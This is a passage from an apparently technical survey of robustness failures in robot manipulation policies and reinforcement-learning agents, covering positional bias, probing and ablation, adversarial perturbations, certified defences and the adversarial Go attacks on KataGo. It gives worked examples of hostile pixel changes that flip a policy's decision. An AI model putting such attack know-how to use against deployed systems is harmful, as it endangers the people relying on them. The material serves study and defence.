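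| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average loss, all ten (points) | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. Both change which movement is correct for a given image, so an arm that repeats a memorised path from its usual starting point will miss. But an arm whose policy locates the cup exactly will also miss if it has never learned to reach from the new pose, and success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

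Fei and colleagues tested how much the models rely on camera images by replacing them with black frames. When the images from both cameras were black, the success rate fell almost to zero. When only the main camera's images were black, three models that also have a wrist camera still achieved success rates of 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3%. The wrist camera gives a close view of the object and moves with the hand, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT is much more robust to changes in light and camera angle than the version without a wrist camera.

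### Reaching for where the object used to be

The layout column combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects to the table and moving the target. For π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, the added objects reduced success only slightly, while moving the target reduced it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have a positional bias, meaning they memorised where the target was in training instead of learning to recognise it.

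An arm can fail by going to the wrong place or by reaching the right object and dropping it, and a lower success rate does not distinguish the two. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA, π0, π0-FAST and the newer π0.5 on five tasks from the Object suite, with the target and another object swapped. The first five models almost always closed the gripper where the target had been in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

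The arm grasps competently at the wrong place rather than fumbling or stopping, much as the CoinRun agent ran competently past the coin. This behavior is much stronger evidence of positional bias than the lower success rates.

### Instructions that make no difference

Rewriting the instruction cost OpenVLA-OFT only 15.6 points, which might suggest that it understands many ways of phrasing a request. But a policy that ignores the instruction would do just as well. If

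π(a | image, text) = π(a | image)

for every text, then no change of wording can alter the action. As with the reading stuck on "red", researchers need a second test, in which the meaning changes and the action should change with it.

For this second test, Fei and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the scene the same, for example replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object. When the models were given a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite barely changed, and Fei and colleagues reported a significant loss only on the Long suite.

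In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a different pattern with blank instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives results for models told only to "do something". The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model and instruction | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, normal | 99.2 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
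| OpenVLA-OFT, blank | 96.0 | 58.0 | 12.0 | not reported |
| X-VLA, normal | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 87.6 |
| X-VLA, blank | 60.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| π0.5, blank | 22.0 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 56.6 |
| π0.5, "do something" | 56.2 | 47.8 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
| π0, "do something" | 43.4 | 29.2 | 2.2 | 30.2 |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would score 10%. Without a proper instruction, policies score between 2% and 12%. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can infer the task from the image alone. Fei and colleagues report a large drop in scores only on the Long suite. This is hard to accept for the Goal suite, unless something in the images of their version revealed the task.

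Using linear probes, Grant and colleagues could also read the instruction from the activations of every language-following model they tested. In four of the five models, the instruction had less influence than the image whenever the scene revealed the task. The representation of the instruction thus has almost no effect in some scenes and is essential in others, so a test in one suite can't establish whether a model uses it.

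A blank instruction is also an unusual input, so some of the loss may come from its strangeness rather than from the missing information. π0.5 scored 22.0% on the Object suite with a blank instruction and 56.2% with "do something", though neither names an object. The two scores come from different studies, whose setups may differ, but Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also found that empty instructions strongly affected π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model without instructions. That model scored 44.6% over 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions.

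A model that fails to follow an instruction may still change its movements in response to it. Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place that the scene's original task required. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so the instruction only changed which memorised place they went to.

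*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports an intermediate result, with grasps scattered around both the requested object and the one from the training task. OpenVLA-OFT can do without its instruction on the Object suite, but it does not simply ignore language. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant clauses to instructions in *LIBERO-MOR*, leaving the original request in place, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.4% of its undisturbed level, while several other models kept more than 60% of theirs.

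### Training on the changes

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with their seven kinds of change and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall success rate under the changes rose from 67.9% to about 79.5%. With a moved camera, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, well below UniVLA's 46.2%.

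On a different benchmark, the same model later did no better than the version without the extra training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports averages of 59.2% for the retrained model and 59.3% for the earlier version under changes made before an episode, and 63.8% and 64.3% under changes made during one. On the Goal tasks, the retrained model never succeeded under the benchmark's fixed camera change, although its training had helped most with moved cameras. The test used only eight tasks, two of them from the Goal suite, so this failure may reflect one severe camera setting more than a general weakness to camera changes. Still, the training seems to have prepared the model for particular changes without making it generally robust.

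*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the results of training π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks. After this training, the model's average success on other tasks rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of the gain came from one of the five kinds of change, obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success with a moved object rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%.

### Combined changes and changes in mid-task

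The next table lists three benchmarks from 2026 that test newer models under harder conditions. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) applies several changes at once, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes changes that happen while the arm is moving. *LIBERO-MOR* disturbs the images, the instruction, the readings of the arm's position, the motor commands or the scene.

| Study | Policies tested | Changes | Main result |
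|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and Kasahara | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, SmolVLA, VLA-JEPA, PredVLA | Six kinds, singly and all at once, at three strengths | Up to 34.5% of cases changed outcome when the changes were combined |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | OpenVLA, four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, X-VLA, GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, Cosmos Policy, FastWAM, LingBot-VA, Anchor-Align, RIPT-VLA | 22 kinds before an episode, 20 during it | Success of 64–98% fell to 34–71% and 35–82%, respectively |
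| Chen and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T N1.7, AVA-VLA, TBD-VLA, CogACT | 22 kinds at three strengths | Success of 79–97% fell to 40–63% |

Sawada and Kasahara tested each policy on 400 fixed combinations of task, starting state and settings for the changes. For each, they ran the six changes separately and then all together. In an emergent failure, the policy passes all six separate tests but fails the combined one. In a compensated success, it fails at least one separate test but passes the combined one. If Rₑ and R_c are the rates of these two outcomes, the difference between the share of cases that pass the combined test and the share that pass all six separate tests is

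I = R_c − Rₑ.

For OpenVLA-OFT at medium strength, Rₑ was 13.50% and R_c was 13.75%. They differed by only 0.25 points, yet the outcome changed in 27.25% of cases. An average can therefore stay nearly the same while the situations in which a robot fails change considerably.

Some of these switches could be due to chance. If a policy had an independent 95% chance of success in every run, whatever the conditions, it would pass all six separate tests 73.5% of the time, and the two kinds of switch together would occur in about 29% of cases. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies whose output is partly random and found similar rates, but chance would also produce this result. It would be more informative to know whether the same cases switched again. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of those three policies, so its result is harder to attribute to chance.

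Changes during an episode test whether a policy can use new information. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares policies that receive live images with the same policies given an image frozen just before the change. When the target moved mid-task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and in none with the frozen one. When the target stayed put, live images raised its success rate by about 51 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT evidently uses vision to guide a familiar movement but hardly uses it to find a target's new position.

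Other losses during an episode have little to do with memorised places. Pausing the arm after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 points for π0.5, Anchor-Align, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, and brought all four within four points of their undisturbed scores. Pausing does not change what a policy has learned, so much of the loss probably came from acting during the disturbance. However, pausing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 15.7 points.

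The most dramatic result in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* needs checking. Five policies scored between 70% and 99% under two changes separately but only 9% to 13% under both together. The combination may have made most of the eight test tasks impossible, since solving just one task would give 12.5%. It would be surprising if such different policies all failed the same way, and the human checks described for the benchmark appear to cover only single changes.

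The headline figures of *LIBERO-MOR* may also overstate the harm from its 22 changes. Even the least harmful change, extra objects on the table, reduced the models' success to an average of 78% of its undisturbed level. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success at all three strengths of motion blur, although the strongest blur was three times as wide as the weakest. Something common to all the disturbed runs may therefore lower success. Comparing weak and strong versions of the same change is safer. With stronger blur, OpenVLA-OFT's share of undisturbed success fell from 60.5% to 2.2%, and π0.5's fell from 67.0% to 0.5%.

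### Why a drop in success does not locate the fault

One of the changes in *LIBERO-MOR* delays motor commands by one, three or five steps. Every model did worse as the delay grew, and at five steps the models kept 16% to 45% of their undisturbed success. Averaged over the three delays, they kept 47.7%, close to the 45.9% under motion blur and the 48.5% under irrelevant instructions.

A delay doesn't change the camera image or the instruction, so at the first step the policy computes exactly what it would have without the delay. Its representation of the cup's position is unaffected, but the arm moves too late. This can take the arm into unfamiliar positions, where the representation might also get worse. Blur can damage the representation from the start. Delay and blur produce about the same loss, so the size of a loss doesn't show whether a damaged representation caused it.

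Position errors can have several causes, even though they seem easier to interpret because the arm goes to a specific wrong place. If the arm returns to the cup's old position, the policy could have lost track of the cup, could represent the new position without using it, or could use it but give more weight to memory. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that reach for the old place, or for an object that is no longer there, and cautions that this behaviour does not by itself prove memorisation.

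Probes can show whether the cup's new position is still readable, and activation edits can show whether the arm follows it. A researcher can also run an ablation, which removes an input or blocks part of the network. If behaviour stays the same, the policy did not depend on that input or part in those conditions.

In one ablation, *LIBERO-MOR* replaces all readings of the arm's own position with zeros. OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA kept at most 7% of their undisturbed success. π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T N1.7 and CogACT did about as well as when only a tenth of the readings were missing, so they appear to depend on the readings much less. If those four fail from an unfamiliar starting pose, a poor representation of the arm's joints is less likely to be the reason.

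### What the arm sees and what it does

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the π models to find out which explanation holds when an object is moved. These models process the image, the instruction and the planned movement as separate groups of tokens, and attention controls how much one group draws on another. In π0.5, attention from the object's name shifted to its new place in the image. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on it rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle, and this weakness was present before the models were trained on LIBERO.

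Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not whether that information affects the movement. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes from the instruction to the action in π0.5. On the first route, information flows from the instruction into parts of the image, which then pass information about the named object to the action. The second route runs directly from the instruction to the action.

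They tested each block over 200 episodes with moved targets, using a stricter count that excluded places where another training task could have sent the arm. The unmodified policy reached the target in 29 episodes. It never reached the target when the route through the image was blocked. When the direct route was blocked, it reached the target in 64 episodes, and grasps at the old place fell by nearly half. With the target in its usual place and the direct route blocked, the arm reached it in 199 of 200 episodes.

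The fall from 29 to 0 could partly reflect general damage, since blocking the image's access to the instruction disturbs much of the network. The rise from 29 to 64 is much harder to explain that way, because random damage would rarely make an arm better at finding a moved object. The rise suggests that π0.5 represents and uses the new position, but that a memorised position supplied by the direct route usually overrides it, which in the cup example corresponds to a w that is large but less than 1.

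π0 never reached for the moved target under either block, which fits the finding that its attention does not follow the object. The two models make the same visible mistake, but apparently for different reasons. Weakening the shortcut may help π0.5, whereas π0 probably has to learn to locate the object first.

Zhang and colleagues turned their test into a repair for π0.5, which plans a movement by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it along a predicted velocity v. At each adjustment, they also compute the velocity with each route blocked. The effect of a route is the difference that blocking it makes:

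v_g = v − v(image route blocked) and v_d = v − v(direct route blocked).

They then strengthen the first effect and subtract the second:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

Suppose positive velocities point towards the moved cup and negative ones towards its old place. The velocity v is −1, and it becomes −3 with the image route blocked and +1 with the direct route blocked. Then v_g is 2 and v_d is −2, and with a = b = 1 the corrected velocity is +3, so the arm heads for the cup. To block the image route, the repair blocks only the main camera's access to the words that name objects.

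On Object suite tasks with moved objects, the repair raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The repair requires no training, and the policy does not need to be given the object's location. Nearly half of the attempts still missed the target, so competition between the two routes cannot fully explain the failures.

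Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while the policy worked on another task in a different scene. π0.5 repeated the movement from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there.

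Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why these models fail after small displacements. But the edit in π0.5 overwrote late layers of the part that generates movements. Activations so close to the output have to specify a movement, whether the policy chose it by looking or from memory. Overwriting them also leaves the network little chance to react to the new scene. The replay shows where the movement is stored, but the blocked routes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of how the policy chooses it.

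The fault may also lie in carrying out a correct choice. Li, Blank and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, studied policies that select short movements from a fixed library, then position and adjust them. They took a successful reference policy π and replaced each of its movements with the nearest one in the library, positioned and adjusted to match. They then let the weaker policy L choose the movement while the reference still positioned and adjusted it, a hybrid they call L_idx. With SR for success rate, the weaker policy's shortfall splits into three parts:

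SR(π) − SR(L) = [SR(π) − SR_ref] + [SR_ref − SR(L_idx)] + [SR(L_idx) − SR(L)].

Here SR_ref is the reference's success rate when it has to use the library. The first bracket gives the drop in success from using the library, the second the drop from poor choices, and the third the drop from poor positioning and adjustment. On 90 LIBERO tasks with a library of 256 movements, using the library did not lower success, poor choices lowered it by at most 2 points, and poor positioning and adjustment lowered it by up to 12.

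The tasks were familiar, so these figures do not explain the failures with moved cups or cameras. But researchers could repeat the same substitution under a shift. If someone moved the cup and the arm still chose the right movement but made it in the wrong place, a better representation of which task to perform would not help.

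## Small or hostile input changes and worst-case guarantees

A policy can also fail after a change to its input that is too small for a person to notice. Whether this can happen depends on how much the network amplifies the change, which a Lipschitz constant measures. For the encoder φ, it is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Constants multiply, so if the encoder has a constant of 2 and the readout 0.75, the whole policy's constant is at most 1.5.

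Suppose the car's camera has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The encoder multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results to get a reading r, which is positive for a red light and negative for a green one. The readout makes the car brake with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³ʳ). One picture of a red light gives r = 0.5, so the car brakes with probability 82%.

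An adversary now changes every pixel by 0.005, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the rest. The reading falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1, to −0.5, and the probability of braking falls to 18%. The change to the image has length 0.5, so by the Lipschitz constants the probability can move by at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it actually moves by 0.64.

If each pixel had instead moved up or down by 0.005 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled, and the reading would typically have moved by about 0.01. A hostile change can therefore move the reading a hundred times as far as random noise of the same size, so a policy that works well with a noisy camera may still be easy to attack.

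The worst-case guarantee depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Here that is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so no change to the image shorter than 0.25 can make the encoder's reading for a red light negative. A low constant alone doesn't make a policy safe. Halving all the encoder's weights would halve its constant, but it would also halve the reading, and the same attack would still turn it negative.

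### Attacks through overlapping features

Superposition gives an adversary another way to add up small effects, because raising one feature also shifts the readouts of overlapping features. Suppose 100 features, all unrelated to traffic lights, each have a cosine of −0.1 with the "red" direction. Raising each of them by only 0.05 lowers the reading for "red" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In the very small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice, since other explanations exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues more confidently that it is at least one cause. On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because they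 affect many unrelated features that overlap with the target.

Using public datasets and synthetic toy models, Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Their argument covers a network's response to a single input, so it doesn't establish how much interference between features contributes to the failures of policies that act over many steps.

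### An adversary between the world and the policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an adversary that alters what the policy observes at every step. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. In the state-adversarial version, the policy sees not the true state s but another state, ν(s), which the adversary picks from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state and the reward still depend on s and that action. In the paper's example, a car with a small error in its GPS position drives into a wall.

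An adversary can change which policy is best. In a toy problem with three states, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state, but an adversary that can replace its observation with any of the three states reduces that to 0. Choosing each action by coin toss has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because the choice doesn't depend on the observation. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. With this adversary, no policy is best from every state, so a problem with an adversary may have no optimal policy.

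Zhang and colleagues then limited how much a given policy can lose:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

- V(s) is the expected return from state s without an adversary. Rewards t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as immediate ones, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Ṽ(s) is the expected return from s against the strongest adversary.
- ŝ is any state in B(s), the set that the adversary may show in place of s.
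- D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the car can only brake or coast and its probability of braking falls from 82% to 18%, D is 0.64.
- α is a constant that depends on γ and on R, the largest size of any single reward, but not on the policy.

The paper gives α = 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], which is slightly too small. For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and a state s has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and stays in s, while action B gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where every later reward is −1. The policy always plays A in s, so V(s) = 2. The adversary shows it a different state, in which it plays B 10% of the time. The expected return falls to about 1.27, a loss of 0.73. With R = 1 and D = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a maximum loss of 0.60.

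A correct constant is α = 2R/(1 − γ)², which allows 0.80 in this example. At each step, the adversary can shift at most a share D of the probability from one action to another. Returns lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so shifting all of the probability lowers the expected return by at most 2R/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted losses over all steps multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ). The original proof appears to omit that factor from one of its two terms, and restoring it gives the constant above. The printed value is at most 25% too low, and about 1% too low at γ = 0.99, so the error does not undermine the method built on it.

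The bound is too loose to certify most policies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000, while no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore useful only if the action probabilities never move by more than one percentage point.

### Penalising changes in action

The bound is more useful as a guide to training, because it suggests penalising a policy whose actions change when the adversary alters what it sees. For a policy that draws a single continuous action, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, the penalty added to the training objective is proportional to

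Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²,

summed over the states the policy visits. At each update, the algorithm looks for the allowed alteration that moves the mean action most, or computes an upper limit on that movement, and adjusts the network to reduce it. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, the penalty instead encourages the best action to keep its lead over the others under every allowed alteration.

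The penalty is a regulariser, a term that favours one kind of solution among those that score well. It covers only visited states, whereas the bound depends on the largest change over all states, so training with the penalty doesn't by itself establish a guarantee. The penalty also applies to actions rather than representations, so the car's internal reading for "red" could still swing widely under attack if the readout stopped responding to the swings.

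Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated walking robots and Atari games. They attacked each robot policy in five ways, and the table gives the average return under the most damaging one. In the Atari games, the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
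|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Random noise of the same maximum size did not reduce the ordinary Humanoid policy's return (5,648), but the strongest attack cut it by more than 80%. In Pong, attacks too faint to see lowered the ordinary policy's score from the best possible to the worst. With the penalty, Zhang and colleagues could prove that no permitted attack would change any of the policy's actions in Pong or Freeway. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, they could prove this for only 47.5% of actions.

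The alternative of attacking the policy during ordinary training worked badly. A Humanoid policy attacked on half of its training steps scored 234 without an attack and 98 with one.

Better adversaries have since made this kind of adversarial training more practical. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the strongest adversary against a frozen policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the state it shows the policy and its reward is the policy's loss. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the adversary too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this with ATLA, a method that alternates between updating the adversary and updating the policy.

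### Guarantees from added noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) guarantees a minimum return over a whole episode, even if an attack changes some of the actions. In Pong, for example, a wrong move rarely matters while the ball is far from the paddle.

Their method, policy smoothing, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number the policy observes, both in training and in use. The adversary adds a change εₜ to the observation at each step t, and may choose it after seeing everything that has happened so far. Its only limit is a budget B for the episode:

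√(Σ ‖εₜ‖²) ≤ B.

Suppose the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it. In the worst case, success depends on a single noise value z and happens only if z is below some threshold c. Then p = Φ(c/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal function, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). An adversary that spends its whole budget on that one value adds B to it. Success now requires z + B to be below c, which has probability

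Φ((c − B)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that a fixed shift of length B cannot lower the probability of any event from p by more than this. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for an adversary that adapts during the episode.

If a policy's success rate without an attack, p, is 95% and the attack budget B equals the noise level σ, the policy will succeed at least 74% of the time under any attack within the budget. If B is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 36%. More noise reduces B/σ, but it also makes the observations harder to use, which lowers p.

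To guarantee an average return rather than a success rate, one applies the formula to the probability of reaching each level of return. Suppose a policy earns 10 in 80% of episodes, 4 in 19% and nothing in 1%, for an average of 8.76. It earns at least 4 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.80. With B = σ, these probabilities can fall no lower than about 0.91 and 0.44, so the average return is at least 4 × 0.91 + 6 × 0.44, or about 6.3. Kumar and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 episodes per task and allowed for sampling error.

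In a single round of Pong and in Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended policy earned under attack. The smoothed policies also earned much more than their guaranteed returns under a practical attack, which could mean that the guarantees are conservative or that the attack was weak. Later papers compute guarantees in other ways. *CROP* (2021) uses a Lipschitz constant for the episode's total reward and can also bound a percentile of the return, while *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) searches directly for the lower bound on the average return.

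The budget covers the whole episode, so small changes to each frame use it up quickly. A Pong frame has 84 × 84 pixels, so changing every pixel by 1/255 produces a change of length about 0.33 in one frame and 3.3 over 100 frames. The guarantee has to cover the larger figure. Kumar and colleagues found that their guarantees did not scale to a full game.

A new camera position changes the input far more than any useful budget allows. If it changed half the pixels in an 84 × 84 image by 0.3, the change would have a length of about 18 in one frame and 180 over 100 frames. The formula would guarantee almost nothing unless σ were comparably large, and noise that strong would make the image unreadable. The guarantee also assumes the world behaves as it did when p was measured, so it does not cover wet roads or slower motors. The policy may cope with any of these changes, but the certificate is no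 evidence that it will.

### Legal moves that beat KataGo

An adversary can exploit a policy by steering the world into a state that the policy handles badly, without directly altering the policy's observations. The best-known examples come from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. A group that the opponent cannot capture is alive, and judging which groups are alive is a basic skill.

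KataGo is a superhuman Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. It also searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they could query but whose weights they could not see. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

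The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points, so the researchers added a rule against such passes. They then trained a second adversary against this version, using 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Against KataGo without the added rule, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

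This adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo receives the exact board position, so a defence against altered observations does not address this attack. A Go program whose moves never changed under small input noise could still lose all of these games.

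### What the lost games suggest about KataGo's network

In these games, KataGo fails to save ring-shaped groups that a human would save. For most of a losing game, it also typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search makes its estimates in decisive positions more accurate but doesn't remove the weakness.

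The network seems to have learned a way of judging whether groups are alive that works on ordinary shapes but fails on rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn about rings. They also state that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes at all.

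There is less evidence from inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

These channels are a plausible place to look for the fault, but the researchers did not report editing them to see whether KataGo's moves improved. The network's activations clearly changed when the ring was broken, which counts somewhat against the claim that it does not represent rings. The network might detect the ring but misclassify whether it is alive, or it might classify the ring correctly but fail to use the result in later layers. One could distinguish these possibilities by training a probe for "this group can be captured" on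 ordinary groups and rings together, then editing the direction it finds.

### Defences that stop one adversary at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08% of its training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

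Tseng and colleagues tested adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They also trained their own version over nine rounds, alternately improving the adversary and KataGo. The table shows how often adversaries beat each version.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
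| December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same defence | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more attack positions added | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped. Attacks on the defended versions generally took more computing for each gain in win rate, and the nine-round version almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the new adversary won 81% of games against that version with less than 5% as much computing as the defence used.

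KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues also replaced it with a vision transformer, but a ring attack beat this version too, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness.

The successful attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These details have little effect on the best move, and humans find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's play changes with these details, so its behaviour is unstable. Tseng and colleagues infer from wins and losses alone that its representations don't carry over smoothly from one ring to another. The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not describe later versions.

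### How robust training methods compare in 2026

The Go defences failed against variants they had not been trained on. *RobustRLlib*, the comparison by Chen and colleagues mentioned in the first section, examines more broadly how training methods handle unfamiliar changes. Its main test covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking and driving. The researchers trained each algorithm five times with no information about the test conditions, then froze the policies and evaluated them under 220 perturbation settings.

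The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest quarter of shifts and by 5.1 points under the most severe, on a scale based on fixed reference returns for each task. Both groups got worse as the shifts grew. Some narrowing of the lead is expected when all scores fall, so it doesn't prove that robust training becomes proportionally less useful.

Some methods worked well against changes they were not designed for. A version of ATLA with a memory and the penalty of Zhang and colleagues was designed for altered observations, but it also did best under altered actions. Domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction during training, did best under both changed physics and delayed actions. The two methods build on different standard algorithms, whose strength explains part of these results.

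Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings usually performed little better than the standard algorithms they were built on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recordings may cover too few of the test conditions.

Even the best methods do poorly when several shifts happen together. Chen and colleagues tested two methods, the strongest that learns by interacting with the environment and the strongest that learns from recordings, on a hopping robot and on an arm that pushes an object. Under combined shifts, both methods scored less than half of what they scored with no shift, and did worse than under any one of those shifts alone.

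A policy can also score well while behaving unsafely. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation and a method designed for safety both achieved 99.6% of the possible performance. The safety method stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84% of episodes, and domain randomisation in none.

The study's test of the robot policy π0.5 shows that the size of an input change is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. After further training on inserting a battery into a computer mouse, the policy kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, yet barely reduced performance. Blur removes the fine detail that a robot needs to line up a battery, while a brighter image keeps most of it. Under a guarantee that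 measures changes by distance in pixel space, the brightness change would still count as the greater threat.

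## How further training can erode a policy's representations

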